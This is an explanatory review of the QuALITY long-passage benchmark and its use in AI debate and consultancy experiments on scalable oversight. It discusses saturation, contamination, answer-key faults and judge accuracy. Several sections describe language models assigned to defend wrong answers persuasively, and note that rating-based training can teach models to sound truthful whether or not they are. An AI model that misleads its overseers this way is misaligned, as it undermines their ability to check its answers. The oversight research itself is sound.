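# Saturation and contamination of long-passage question benchmarks in AI debate research

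## What are long-passage question benchmarks, and how do debate experiments use them?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, used to score AI systems. In a long-passage question benchmark, the tasks are questions about texts of several thousand words, and answering them requires understanding a good part of the text. Researchers wrote these benchmarks to measure reading comprehension in language models, the systems behind chatbots. AI safety researchers have since used one of them, QuALITY, to test debate, a procedure in which two AI systems (or people) argue for opposing answers and a less informed or less able judge picks one. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides on work in progress, Bowman called QuALITY the "primary testbed for debate so far".

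### Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors

Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate or rank a model's answers, then pushing the model towards answers that score well. This works only if the raters can recognise a good answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors.

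Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced debate to the field in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither fact, and each agent raised one because it hurt the other's case. The proposal rests on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

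Irving and his co-authors support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. If one agent gives it a solution to check, it can settle those in NP. If two agents debate before it for a polynomial number of turns, and both play perfectly, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which theorists believe is much larger than NP. The judge follows only the one sequence of arguments and replies that the agents chose, out of all the possible ones, and checks where it ends. The judge and the debaters see the same question and differ only in how much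 they can compute, whereas in most experiments on QuALITY they differ in another way.

Experiments also need to compare debate with another form of help, because beating an unaided judge shows only that some help is better than none. The usual comparison is consultancy, which Michael and his co-authors introduced. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so the judge starts with the same even odds as in a debate between one right and one wrong answer. This setup also stands in for the worst outcome of training on human ratings, a model that defends falsehoods well. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a single debater, so the judge reads about the same amount per round either way. Consultancy is also close to how people already use chatbots. *Human-LLM Deliberation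 as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares it to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

Questions for a debate experiment are hard to choose. The researchers must know the right answers to score the judge, but the judge must be unable to find them alone, or the judge can ignore the debate. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) address this with a design called sandwiching, which they credit to Ajeya Cotra. The researchers pick a task on which a model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get correct answers from the model without expert help, and experts mark the results only at the end. A benchmark with known answers can replace the experts, which makes the experiment far cheaper.

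Bowman and colleagues set a five-minute limit on QuALITY, too short for most people to read the story. One of their five participants still scored 89% without any help from the model, compared with 49% for the other four, and they excluded that person from the results. A time limit therefore does not reliably stop a judge from learning enough of the story to answer unaided.

### The construction of QuALITY

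*QuALITY* is short for "Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!". Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built the benchmark at New York University because most language models of the time could take in only a few hundred words at once, and most existing tests required no more. They collected 381 texts with permissive licences. Of these, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and most of those are science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. Another 66 are articles from the magazine *Slate*, and 30 are other non-fiction. The average text has 5,159 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

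Pang and colleagues hired twenty-two freelance writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. The writers read each text in full before writing ten four-option questions about it. Earlier benchmark builders had often saved money by working from summaries or excerpts. The team paid the writers a bonus for questions that were hard but had one clear answer, and used two checks to decide which questions qualified.

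The speed check tested whether someone could find the answer by skimming. Five people read the question and its options, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared, and they had 5 seconds to choose an answer. If most chose wrongly, the question went into QuALITY-HARD. The other check had no time limit. Three to five people read the whole text, answered every question on it, said whether each question was answerable and unambiguous, and named the most tempting wrong option, the "best distractor". Pang and colleagues took the majority answer as the correct one and dropped any question that had no majority answer or that most readers found unclear. They kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions, and 3,360 of those, about half, are in QuALITY-HARD. The whole process cost $9.10 per question.

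Three new readers answered 367 of the questions without a time limit to provide an estimate of human accuracy. Their majority vote matched the official answer on 93.5% of these questions, and on 89.1% of the HARD ones. The best model, DeBERTaV3-large, reached 55.4% overall and 46.7% on HARD questions. It could not process a whole story, so it used about 300 words of sentences selected by a search program.

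When Pang and colleagues gave the models only the question and the four options, the best model scored 43.3%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the wording of the options evidently hints at the answer. They published the answers to 4,609 questions and withheld the answers to the 2,128 test questions. The two experiments described below that hide the story from the judge used the questions with published answers.

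### Taking the passage away from the judge

The earliest debate experiments on QuALITY let judges see the text briefly. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the story, plus a written argument for each of two answers and short excerpts chosen to support it. The excerpts made judges more accurate, but the arguments did not. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added counter-arguments and set a five-minute limit, but the results changed little. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with excerpts alone and 72% to 73% with arguments added.

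Michael and colleagues then ran debates in which the judges could not read the story. The human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could show judges only limited quotes from it. Judges were 84% accurate with debate and 74% with consultancy, a difference that was statistically significant but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage, with judges 78% accurate with debate and 80% with consultancy.

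With *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues made hiding the passage from the judge the standard design. They used only Gutenberg stories and filtered the questions more strictly than QuALITY-HARD does. They kept a question only if every untimed reader answered it correctly and found it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the timed readers answered it correctly. Of the four options, they kept the correct one and the best distractor, so guessing scores 50%.

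Both debaters are language models that can read the full story. The judge, a language model or a person, sees the question, the two answers and the transcript. The debate runs for three rounds. In each round, the debaters write their arguments at the same time, using at most 150 words each, so the transcript is at most 900 words long. A consultant gets 300 words per round. To make the debaters as persuasive as they could without further training, Khan and his co-authors had the model write sixteen versions of each argument and a second model, playing the judge, pick the most convincing.

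The design depends on verified quotations. A debater marks any passage it quotes, and a simple program checks whether the words match the story. If they do, the judge sees the quotation labelled as verified. Judges are instructed to trust only verified quotations. Without such a tool, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different plot, and a judge who had never seen the story could not tell. Irving and his co-authors foresaw this problem when they suggested that agents might reveal small parts of a text too large for the judge. In their account, debate works only if agents cannot lie about the part they reveal.

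The table gives the main results. No-passage accuracy is the score of a judge who sees only the question and answer options (the "naive judge" in Khan et al.). With-passage accuracy is the score of a judge who can also read the whole story (their "expert judge").

| Judge | No passage | Consultancy | Debate | With passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 75.6% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | not measured |

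Without the story, the language-model judges, the strongest of which was GPT-4-Turbo, scored at chance level. Khan and his co-authors also wanted this score as a sign of whether a judge had been trained on the dataset. Human judges did somewhat better than chance without the story, perhaps because the wording of the options contained the same hints that had helped the models of 2021. Debate beat consultancy by a wide margin for both kinds of judge.

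In a tournament among twenty versions of the debaters, those that won more often also made the judge more accurate when they debated copies of themselves. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Michael and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they compared GPT-4 with skilled humans. With humans, judge accuracy was higher in debate (84%, up from 78%) and lower in consultancy (74%, down from 80%). This is probably the most encouraging finding in the literature for using debate on much stronger systems, since it suggests that the method improves as the debaters do.

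It is less clear how much of the gain comes from arguing. Khan and colleagues tested one version in which debaters could only quote and another in which they could only argue. Judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, which agrees with Parrish and her co-authors' finding about excerpts. A verified quotation gives the judge part of the missing story, and a judge with enough well-chosen quotations may need little persuading. The opponent still matters, because under consultancy nobody supplies the quotations that the consultant would rather leave out. When Khan and his co-authors reviewed the human judges' mistakes in consultancy, they found that in 74% of them the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

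### How much of the gap debate closes

An accuracy of 76% or 88% means little until one knows how well the judge could have done. Researchers therefore often report the gap recovered, which is the judge's gain from debate divided by the difference between with-passage and no-passage accuracy:

gap recovered = (debate accuracy − no-passage accuracy) / (with-passage accuracy − no-passage accuracy)

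A value of 0 means the debate didn't help the judge, and 1 means it helped as much as reading the story. For the language-model judges, the value is (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5, or about 0.62. Khan and his co-authors report 60%, from an analysis of 400 questions. For consultancy, the value is only 6 / 44.5, or about 0.13.

Khan and his co-authors never asked people to answer these questions with the story in hand, so they have no full-text score of their own to use in the calculation for human judges. Instead, they cite the 89% that readers with the full text scored on QuALITY-HARD in tests by Pang and colleagues.

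Khan and his co-authors treat that figure as a lower bound because they used a more strictly filtered set of questions, all of which every untimed reader had answered correctly. Michael and colleagues, who filtered in a similar way, put the ceiling at about 92.5% after asking debaters how defensible the official answers were. That number matches the language models' score with the passage only by coincidence.

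| Assumed with-passage accuracy | Gap recovered by debate | Gap recovered by consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 92.5% | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.45 |

A score of 0.97 means debate has closed nearly all of the gap, so these questions leave almost no room to measure a better method, while a score of 0.70 leaves almost a third of the gap open. The uncertain ceiling doesn't affect how debate ranks against consultancy, because both scores have the same denominator, but it does change debate's absolute score.

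There is some reason to favour the lower figures. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judges' votes on each debated question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%. Those judges had never read the story, and a group that had read it should do at least as well. The 89% came from a majority vote of three readers choosing among four options, so it is almost certainly too low for these two-option questions. A single reader's accuracy on them is unknown. The no-passage figure of 60% is also uncertain, since it comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, while the debate figure comes from a batch of 47.

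### Information gaps, capability gaps, saturation and contamination

Hiding the story from the judge creates an information gap, which would disappear if the judge could read the passage. A capability gap is a difference in skill or knowledge that remains when debater and judge see the same material. Scalable oversight mostly concerns capability gaps, and the theory of debate by Irving and his co-authors describes one. Khan and colleagues list this mismatch among their limitations. They had first tried a capability gap, with GPT-4 debating before the weaker Claude 2 on MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, but the debates did not help the judge. Debaters on these questions also tended to concede when they had to defend a wrong answer, whereas a long story nearly always contains a quotation supporting the best distractor. They therefore chose QuALITY partly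 because it worked with the models of 2023. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an objection from Kenton and colleagues (2024) that privileged access and verified quotes limit how fully such experiments can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its maximum that it no longer separates systems or methods. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) divide the difference between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that difference to get a ratio R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), approaches 1 as the leading models become impossible to tell apart. A high index alone does not establish saturation, because the top five models can also have similarly low scores, a condition the researchers call stagnation. They found saturation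 in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's passages, questions or answers in a model's training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have no agreed definition. They often discuss contamination together with memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce or use specific training text, but a model can be trained on a benchmark's answers without memorising most of them. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) trained language models on the private answers to half of a set of newly made database and programming tasks, repeating each training record 32 times, and compared them with versions trained on the other half. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a base of about 25%, which is chance level, so the models still got most of those tasks wrong.

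Saturation and contamination can each occur without the other. If a capable model answers nearly every question about a story written yesterday, the benchmark is saturated but not contaminated. The reverse probably occurred in the debate experiments. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4's training data likely included the public-domain Gutenberg stories, yet the language-model judges of 2024 still scored only 48% without the passage. Keeping test questions private guards against contamination, but Akhtar and colleagues found that it did little to delay saturation, though only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

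Saturation and contamination affect debate experiments in different ways. Saturation concerns how well a model can answer with the story in front of it, and so whether the questions are still hard for a reader who has the text. Contamination matters most for the judge. A debater that saw the story in training gains little, because it has the full text anyway, but a judge that remembers the story has information the experimenters meant to hide from it.

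## How close have models come to the top score on QuALITY?

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (March 2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus scored 90.5% on QuALITY, up from 55.4% for the best model of 2021 and three points below the human score of 93.5%. Leading developers seem to have published no QuALITY scores since 2024, so the view that today's models answer nearly every question correctly is partly inferred from their progress on other tasks. The older scores are also hard to compare because they come from different sets of questions and different prompts, and changing either can move a score by more than that three-point gap.

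### From extracts to whole passages

DeBERTaV3-large, the best model of 2021, worked from short extracts, as did most of the others. Pang and colleagues also tried Longformer, which could take in 4,096 tokens, less than the average passage. A variant called LED could take in 16,384, about twice the longest passage, but they still had to shorten texts to fit the available memory. The extra text evidently did not help these models, which had not learned to use it. Neither scored above 39.5%, less than DeBERTaV3-large scored with no passage.

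Pang and colleagues ran an oracle test to see how much a better search program could raise scores. Their ordinary search programs picked the sentences most similar to the question, while the oracle test picked those most similar to the correct answer, which no real system would know. The best score rose to 78.3%, still about 15 points below the human figure. They concluded that the questions require reasoning over the full passage, not just extracts.

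The oracle test's score of 78.3% was not a limit on retrieval in general, because it also depended on how well a 2021 model could read the extracts. In June 2023, a Stanford team paired GPT-4 with RAPTOR, a retrieval system that builds a tree of summaries from a text and searches it. The pair scored 82.6% without being told any answers. The comparison is imperfect, because the two scores come from different questions (the oracle test used the validation set, whose answers are public) and a summary can carry information from all over a story.

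Since then, context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, have grown far beyond what QuALITY requires. Anthropic gave Claude 2.1 a window of 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 words, enough for 38 average QuALITY passages. According to *CorpusQA* (2026), most frontier models now accept 128,000 tokens, and a few are claimed to accept a million. Models have also improved in ways other than window size. Anthropic found that its models sometimes missed information in the middle of a long text and updated Claude 2.1 to address this. A version of GPT-3.5 with a window about as large as LED's scored 74.7% on QuALITY, nearly twice LED's best result.

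The GPT-3.5 result comes from the leaderboard that Pang and colleagues maintain. They withhold the test answers and score every ranked entry themselves on the same 2,128 questions, so these are the most comparable scores available. The table shows the main steps toward the top score.

| Date | System | What the model read | Full test set | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | DeBERTaV3-large | Extracts of about 300 words | 55.4% | 46.1% |
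| May 2022 | CoLISA, built on DeBERTaV3-large | Extracts | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| June 2023 | GPT-4 with RAPTOR | Retrieved text and summaries | 82.6% | 76.2% |
| January 2024 | GPT-3.5, 16K window | Long-context input | 74.7% | 64.3% |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o with RAPTOR | Retrieved text and summaries | 83.1% | 77.3% |
| (comparison) | Majority vote of three people | Whole passage | 93.5% | 89.1% |

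When the leaderboard was last updated, in September 2024, the best entry was ten points below the human figure. Models could almost certainly have scored higher by then, because the top two entries rely on retrieval and nobody had submitted results from Claude 3 Opus or any other leading model given the whole passage.

### Scores in the developers' own reports

Developers' scores are higher but harder to compare, partly because the number of worked examples in the prompt varies from none (zero-shot) to one (one-shot) or five (five-shot). HyperAI's *Question Answering On Quality*, a page that collects published results, lists the five-shot scores Anthropic published in 2023 as 83.2% for Claude 2 and 84.1% for the older Claude 1.3. Anthropic tested Claude 2 again for its Claude 3 report and got 80.5% zero-shot and 84.3% one-shot. Claude 2's three published scores therefore span almost four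 points, and its five-shot score is lower than its one-shot score.

Claude 3 Opus scored 89.2% zero-shot and 90.5% one-shot, and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet scored 84.9% and 85.9%. Anthropic does not say whether it used the test set or the validation set, and it is unclear whether it used the full set of questions or only QuALITY-HARD. The note under its table describes questions chosen so that people who skim the story cannot answer them, which fits only QuALITY-HARD, but the accompanying text compares the results with the full-set figures of 55.4% and 93.5%. The full set seems more likely because Anthropic chose those figures for comparison. In that case, Opus's one-shot score was three points below the human score of 93.5%. If Anthropic used only HARD questions, it was slightly above the human score of 89.1%.

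*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports the highest published scores, with Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 at 95.2% and Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 90.5%. Meta took its questions from the validation set of ZeroSCROLLS, a collection of long-text tests that includes some of QuALITY. The margins of error are wide, at 9.1 points for the top two models. The scores and margins are consistent with a set of just 21 questions, where 20 correct answers would give 95.2% and 19 would give 90.5%. If the set was that small, GPT-4 and GPT-4o differ by one question, and their scores are not evidence that either model reads better than people do.

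A more recent measurement is much lower. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) presents a way to shrink the internal record that a model keeps of a text it has read. Before any shrinking, the model's accuracy was 71.1% on the full set and 75.0% on the 894 questions about the first 50 validation articles. The method requires access to a model's internals, so the model presumably had open weights and was not a leading commercial system. Models of that strength can still improve considerably on QuALITY. The four-point difference also shows how much a score can depend on which articles researchers include.

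### What people expected in 2022

The best score on QuALITY was 62.1% in April 2022, when Bowman explained in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* that his group had asked people to write the arguments for its first debate experiment because language models were still too limited on long texts. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, replied that QuALITY looked "within striking distance for modern ML" and was a good dataset for trying more elaborate forms of debate. He was right about the models, since GPT-4 with RAPTOR passed 80% fourteen months later.

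Forecasters were also asked about the benchmark. In slides from July 2022, Pang and colleagues pointed to three questions on the forecasting site Metaculus about the best score any model would reach on QuALITY-HARD by the start of 2025, 2030 and 2040. Whoever set these dates evidently thought the benchmark might stay difficult for a long time. The questions used a scoring rule modelled on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, which subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer:

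SAT-style score = (correct answers − ⅓ × wrong answers) / all questions

On QuALITY's HARD questions, the best model at the time of the slides had an SAT-style score of 39.6%, and people scored 85.4%. Under this scoring, random guessing among the four options averages zero. By September 2024, the top leaderboard entry had reached 69.7%, so models had closed about two-thirds of the gap with people in a little over two years.

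Opus had probably closed nearly all of the gap. The top leaderboard entry's error rate was about a third higher on HARD questions than on the full set (22.7% against 16.9%). If the same ratio held for Opus, and Anthropic did use the full set, Opus's accuracy on HARD questions would be about 87% and its SAT-style score about 83%. This rough estimate suggests that Opus was already close to the human reference point for the 2025 question, while the 2030 and 2040 questions were still years from closing.

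### Why the practical maximum is below 100%

QuALITY's answer key treats the answer most readers chose as correct, but the majority can be wrong, and some questions have no clearly right answer. Pang and colleagues sorted 500 questions by the reasoning they required and found that about 28% depended on interpretation or symbolism, where careful readers may reasonably differ.

The human figure of 93.5% comes from three new readers, who disagreed with the answer key by majority vote on 24 of 367 questions. Some of those disagreements must be the readers' mistakes and others must be faults in the key, but the published figures don't separate the two. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 96%. A single person would probably do worse than a vote of three. Individual readers in the original checks agreed with the key 91.2% of the time, and even that figure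 is inflated because their votes had helped decide the key.

A perfect reader would therefore score somewhat higher than 93.5%, but probably not 100%. The new readers judged 1.5% of the questions unanswerable or ambiguous. In the original data, before the team dropped the bad questions, the majority answer differed from the question writer's answer in about 4% of cases. The practical maximum is probably between 94% and 98%.

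Faults are likely to be more common in the HARD half, which matters because debate experiments favour hard questions. The three new readers disagreed with the key on 10.9% of HARD questions, compared with 3% of the others. Part of the difference is real difficulty, but most people will also "fail" a question under time pressure if its key is wrong, so a filter for hard questions tends to collect faulty ones too. Khan et al. reduced this problem with a stricter filter, which drops any question on which an untimed reader disagreed with the key.

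Other researchers have tried to repair the questions directly. An, Gong and colleagues (2023) built *L-Eval*, a collection of long-text tests that includes 202 questions on 15 QuALITY stories. They found that existing long-text datasets varied widely in quality and that many questions could not be answered from the text. To find faulty questions, they had Claude read each document, answer the questions and explain its answers. They corrected or removed a question if Claude's answer was far from the official one or if Claude labeled the question unanswerable.

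This procedure cannot flag a wrong reference answer that Claude also gives. It may also favour Claude if some of the removed questions were sound and Claude had misread them. An and colleagues also added a few questions, such as how many words a story contains. Scores on their version are therefore not comparable with scores on the original.

A model that scored 95% on the full test set would agree with the answer key more often than three paid crowdworkers voting together. That would be a real achievement, but the standard is modest, and an expert with more time might match the score. The score would not show how the model found its answers, since it might have used hints in the wording of the options or memorized the story. A score very close to 100% would suggest that the model had seen the key, because it would have to match the key even where the key is wrong.

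### Is QuALITY saturated?

Models can match human readers on a benchmark without saturating it. In the study of 60 benchmarks described earlier, Akhtar and colleagues define a benchmark as saturated when the leading models cannot be told apart and score near the maximum, regardless of how humans score. Their index uses the best observed score as the maximum, so it measures only whether the leading models can be told apart. They count a benchmark as saturated when the index is at least 0.7, and 14 of the 60 scored 0.9 or more.

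They also looked for features associated with a longer useful life. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, but benchmarks with hidden test answers were not. The finding about curation is tentative because the expert-curated and crowdsourced benchmarks differed in age, which makes the effect of curation hard to isolate. When the team analysed all the features together, age and the number of test questions had the most consistent effects, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. QuALITY's age of five years suggests more saturation, while its fairly large test set and its use of question writers trained in literature suggest less.

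The index depends on the gap between the best and fifth-best models and is easy to calculate for QuALITY from the published scores. The table shows the index for three sets of scores, assuming that Anthropic used as many questions as the official test set contains and that Meta used 21.

| Scores used | Best | Fifth-best | Questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, September 2024 | 83.1% | 62.3% | 2,128 | 0.005 |
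| Claude models, one-shot, 2024 | 90.5% | 80.2% | 2,128 (assumed) | 0.14 |
| Models in the Llama 3 report, 2024 | 95.2% | 90.5% | 21 (inferred) | 0.92 |

QuALITY looks clearly unsaturated or heavily saturated depending on the source, and none of the three sources is a good test of saturation. The leaderboard's top five includes a system from 2022, the Claude scores cover strong and weak models from one company, and the Llama 3 comparison has so few questions that almost any group of good models would be hard to tell apart.

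A fair answer would require the scores of five current leading models on the full test set. If they ranged from 92% to 95%, the index would be 0.71, just above the threshold. That result would depend heavily on the formula's use of the square root of the number of questions, which Akhtar and colleagues chose to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. It treats QuALITY's 2,128 questions as if there were only 46. With the actual number, a three-point gap would be about four times its standard error, and the best and fifth-best models would be easy to tell apart. When the team used the actual number across their 60 benchmarks, the ranking changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

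The second condition, closeness to the maximum, is easier to judge. In March 2024, Opus was within about three to eight points of any plausible maximum, and models have since become much better at long texts. On *CorpusQA*, GPT-5 averaged 82% on questions that require combining information from collections of documents of up to 128,000 tokens in total, about 25 times the length of a QuALITY passage. The strongest models of late 2026 are very probably at or near QuALITY's practical maximum, where a large share of the remaining errors come from faults in the answer key.

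## What can a debate experiment still measure once models answer nearly every question?

A high score on QuALITY shows that a model can answer questions about a story it has just read. A debate experiment tests whether a judge who cannot answer a question alone will pick the right side after reading the arguments. Whether saturation undermines that test depends on why the judge needs help. If the judge has the story but reads it less well than the debaters, the experiment relies on a gap in reading ability, which saturation closes. If the researchers hide the story from the judge, the judge still lacks information that the debaters have, however well the debaters read.

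### Judges who read less well than the model

Sandwiching requires a task on which unaided people and the model both do badly but readers with enough time do well. Bowman and colleagues chose QuALITY with a five-minute limit because it met these conditions for the models of 2022. Their participants, working alone, answered 48.6% of the four-option questions correctly. The model, an Anthropic chat assistant, scored 59.2%, or 66.9% when it wrote out its reasoning twenty times and answered from the best-rated attempt. Readers without a time limit had scored 93.5%.

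Before this unaided test, the participants had answered a separate set of 100 questions with help from the assistant, which had the full story and which they could ask anything. They averaged 76.8%, ten points above the model's best score and 28 above their own score without help. Pooling the four participants' answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 86.0%. One participant's most reliable method was to ask for a quotation containing the answer, which could be checked against the story. The group was still overconfident: its pooled confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 89 of the 100 questions, and 12% of those answers were wrong.

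In 2022, the model's best score was 26.6 points below the experts' score. Individual participants closed 37% of that gap, and the pooled group closed 72%. Claude 3 Opus scored about 90% in 2024, roughly three points below the experts. A participant who copied all its answers would beat the pooled group of 2022 without supervising anything. People still cannot read 5,000 words in five minutes, and careful readers still do well, but the experiment also needs a model that makes mistakes an expert would not, and that condition no longer holds.

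Even when a model can answer nearly every question correctly, researchers can tell it to defend a wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues thought debate suited sandwiching because even a normally helpful model will mislead when its assigned side requires it. A person with only five minutes to look at the story would still need to weigh the arguments, but a current language model with the story in front of it could find the answer itself and ignore the debate.

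### Judges who cannot see the story

Hiding the story from the judges removes that shortcut, and general knowledge is little help because the stories are fiction. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the human judges started 91% of debates with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer. The debaters stood in for an AI system that knows things its supervisor does not, and they fill that role whether or not the benchmark is saturated.

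The gap does shrink as the debate goes on. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per round from stories averaging 27,700, so a round could reveal up to 1.8% of the text, and an endless debate would reveal all of it. Michael and his co-authors therefore charged the judge for length:

judge's score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge extended the debate

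A judge who gives each answer 50% and stops at once scores −1. So does a judge who becomes completely certain of the right answer after twenty extensions, by which point they have seen at most slightly more than a third of the story. Long debates therefore don't improve a judge's score, and the experiment measures how much a judge can learn from a small amount of evidence that two opponents have chosen.

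Saturation arguably improves this design. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates between humans where human judges picked the wrong side, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Khan and colleagues likewise concluded that their language-model debaters were the main obstacle to higher accuracy. An expert who overlooks the decisive paragraph is a poor stand-in for a system that knows more than its supervisor, so debaters who read almost perfectly should give a fairer test.

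Hiding the story from the judge also allows the judge to be as strong as the debaters. A capability-gap experiment needs a weaker judge, and Khan and his co-authors suspected that their attempt with Claude 2 failed because the model could not weigh the arguments well enough. With the story hidden, they could use GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, and it distinguished good debaters from bad ones more clearly than weaker judges did.

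Debate adds little when judges already know the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used questions about science and technology and hid no information from the judges. Its language-model judges were right 79.6% of the time before any debate when the researchers had not first given them a false belief. The paper suggests that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief.

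### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden article

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) contains the broadest comparison of the two kinds of gap. The study ran debates on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and a version of the graduate-level science test GPQA that gives the debaters an expert's explanation of the answer. In five others, the judge sees everything the debaters see: the original GPQA, MMLU (exam questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), PrOntoQA (logic puzzles) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The ninth, MMMU, combines college-level questions with images that everyone can see.

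Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. Each debate lasted three rounds, and on each turn the debater wrote four arguments and submitted the one it rated most persuasive. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, which earlier work had shown only for QuALITY. It did not consistently beat a judge who answered without help.

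| Judge | Debate compared with no help, article hidden | Debate compared with no help, text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, the difference between debate and no help was not significant (p = 0.11). On questions that came with an article, every judge did best when it read the article itself.

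Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for tasks without hidden information. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no disadvantage for debate to overcome. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 slightly or not at all. Elasky and colleagues (2026), cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, later found that without hidden information, debate helps only when the debaters can classify answers better than the judge. Researchers therefore cannot make the capability-gap version of QuALITY useful again just by choosing a very weak judge. The judge has to need help reading the passage but still reason well enough to use that help.

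Kenton and colleagues were cautious about their results. They called consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Strong evidence for debate would be judges scoring clearly higher with debate than when answering directly, and ideally as high as judges who have the article. Debate had a clear advantage over direct answering only where they had hidden an article from the judge, and no judge did as well with debate as with the article. They also prompted existing models to debate rather than training them to, although training is the main purpose of the proposal. Developers tune models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for the models. The debaters' earlier training also rewarded honesty, which may have made them worse at defending falsehoods.

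Some results from Kenton and colleagues also suggest that saturation will affect "open" versions of the design more than others. In most debate experiments the researchers assign the answers, but in open versions the consultant or one of the debaters argues for the answer it would have given itself. This is closer to how people would use such a system, and it tests whether a judge notices when a stronger model is wrong. Judges mostly believed a mistaken consultant, but were much better at rejecting a mistaken debater who faced an opponent.

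That test requires the model to make mistakes that judges can catch. On the three tasks with an article, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer 88% of the time, so it was wrong on about 46 of the 384 questions. A model that was right 97% of the time would be wrong on about 12. Some of those 12 would probably have a faulty answer key, so a judge who agreed with a correct model would be marked wrong. Assigning answers avoids this shortage of mistakes because the model has to argue for a wrong answer in half the consultancies and on one side of every debate.

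### Is a hidden passage a fair model of oversight?

A debate over a story solves a problem that the researchers created by withholding the story from the judge. A person can read the story in 15 to 30 minutes, and a current model can take it in at once. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, even the weakest judge gained more from the article than from a debate about it, so a supervisor who has the evidence and the time to read it should do so.

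The design is easier to defend as a small-scale version of cases where nobody can read all the evidence. Khan and colleagues give the example of a debate about a scientific question that draws on the published literature. The judge could check any passage a debater cites but could not read everything the debaters had read. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether results from stories of about 7,000 tokens carry over to bodies of evidence thousands of times larger.

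Relying on verified quotations is harder to defend when the model's advantage is knowledge it absorbed in training, because no program can check that knowledge against a source text. Kenton and colleagues list this reliance among QuALITY's drawbacks, and doubt that supervisors of advanced AI will have a tool for verifying quotations.

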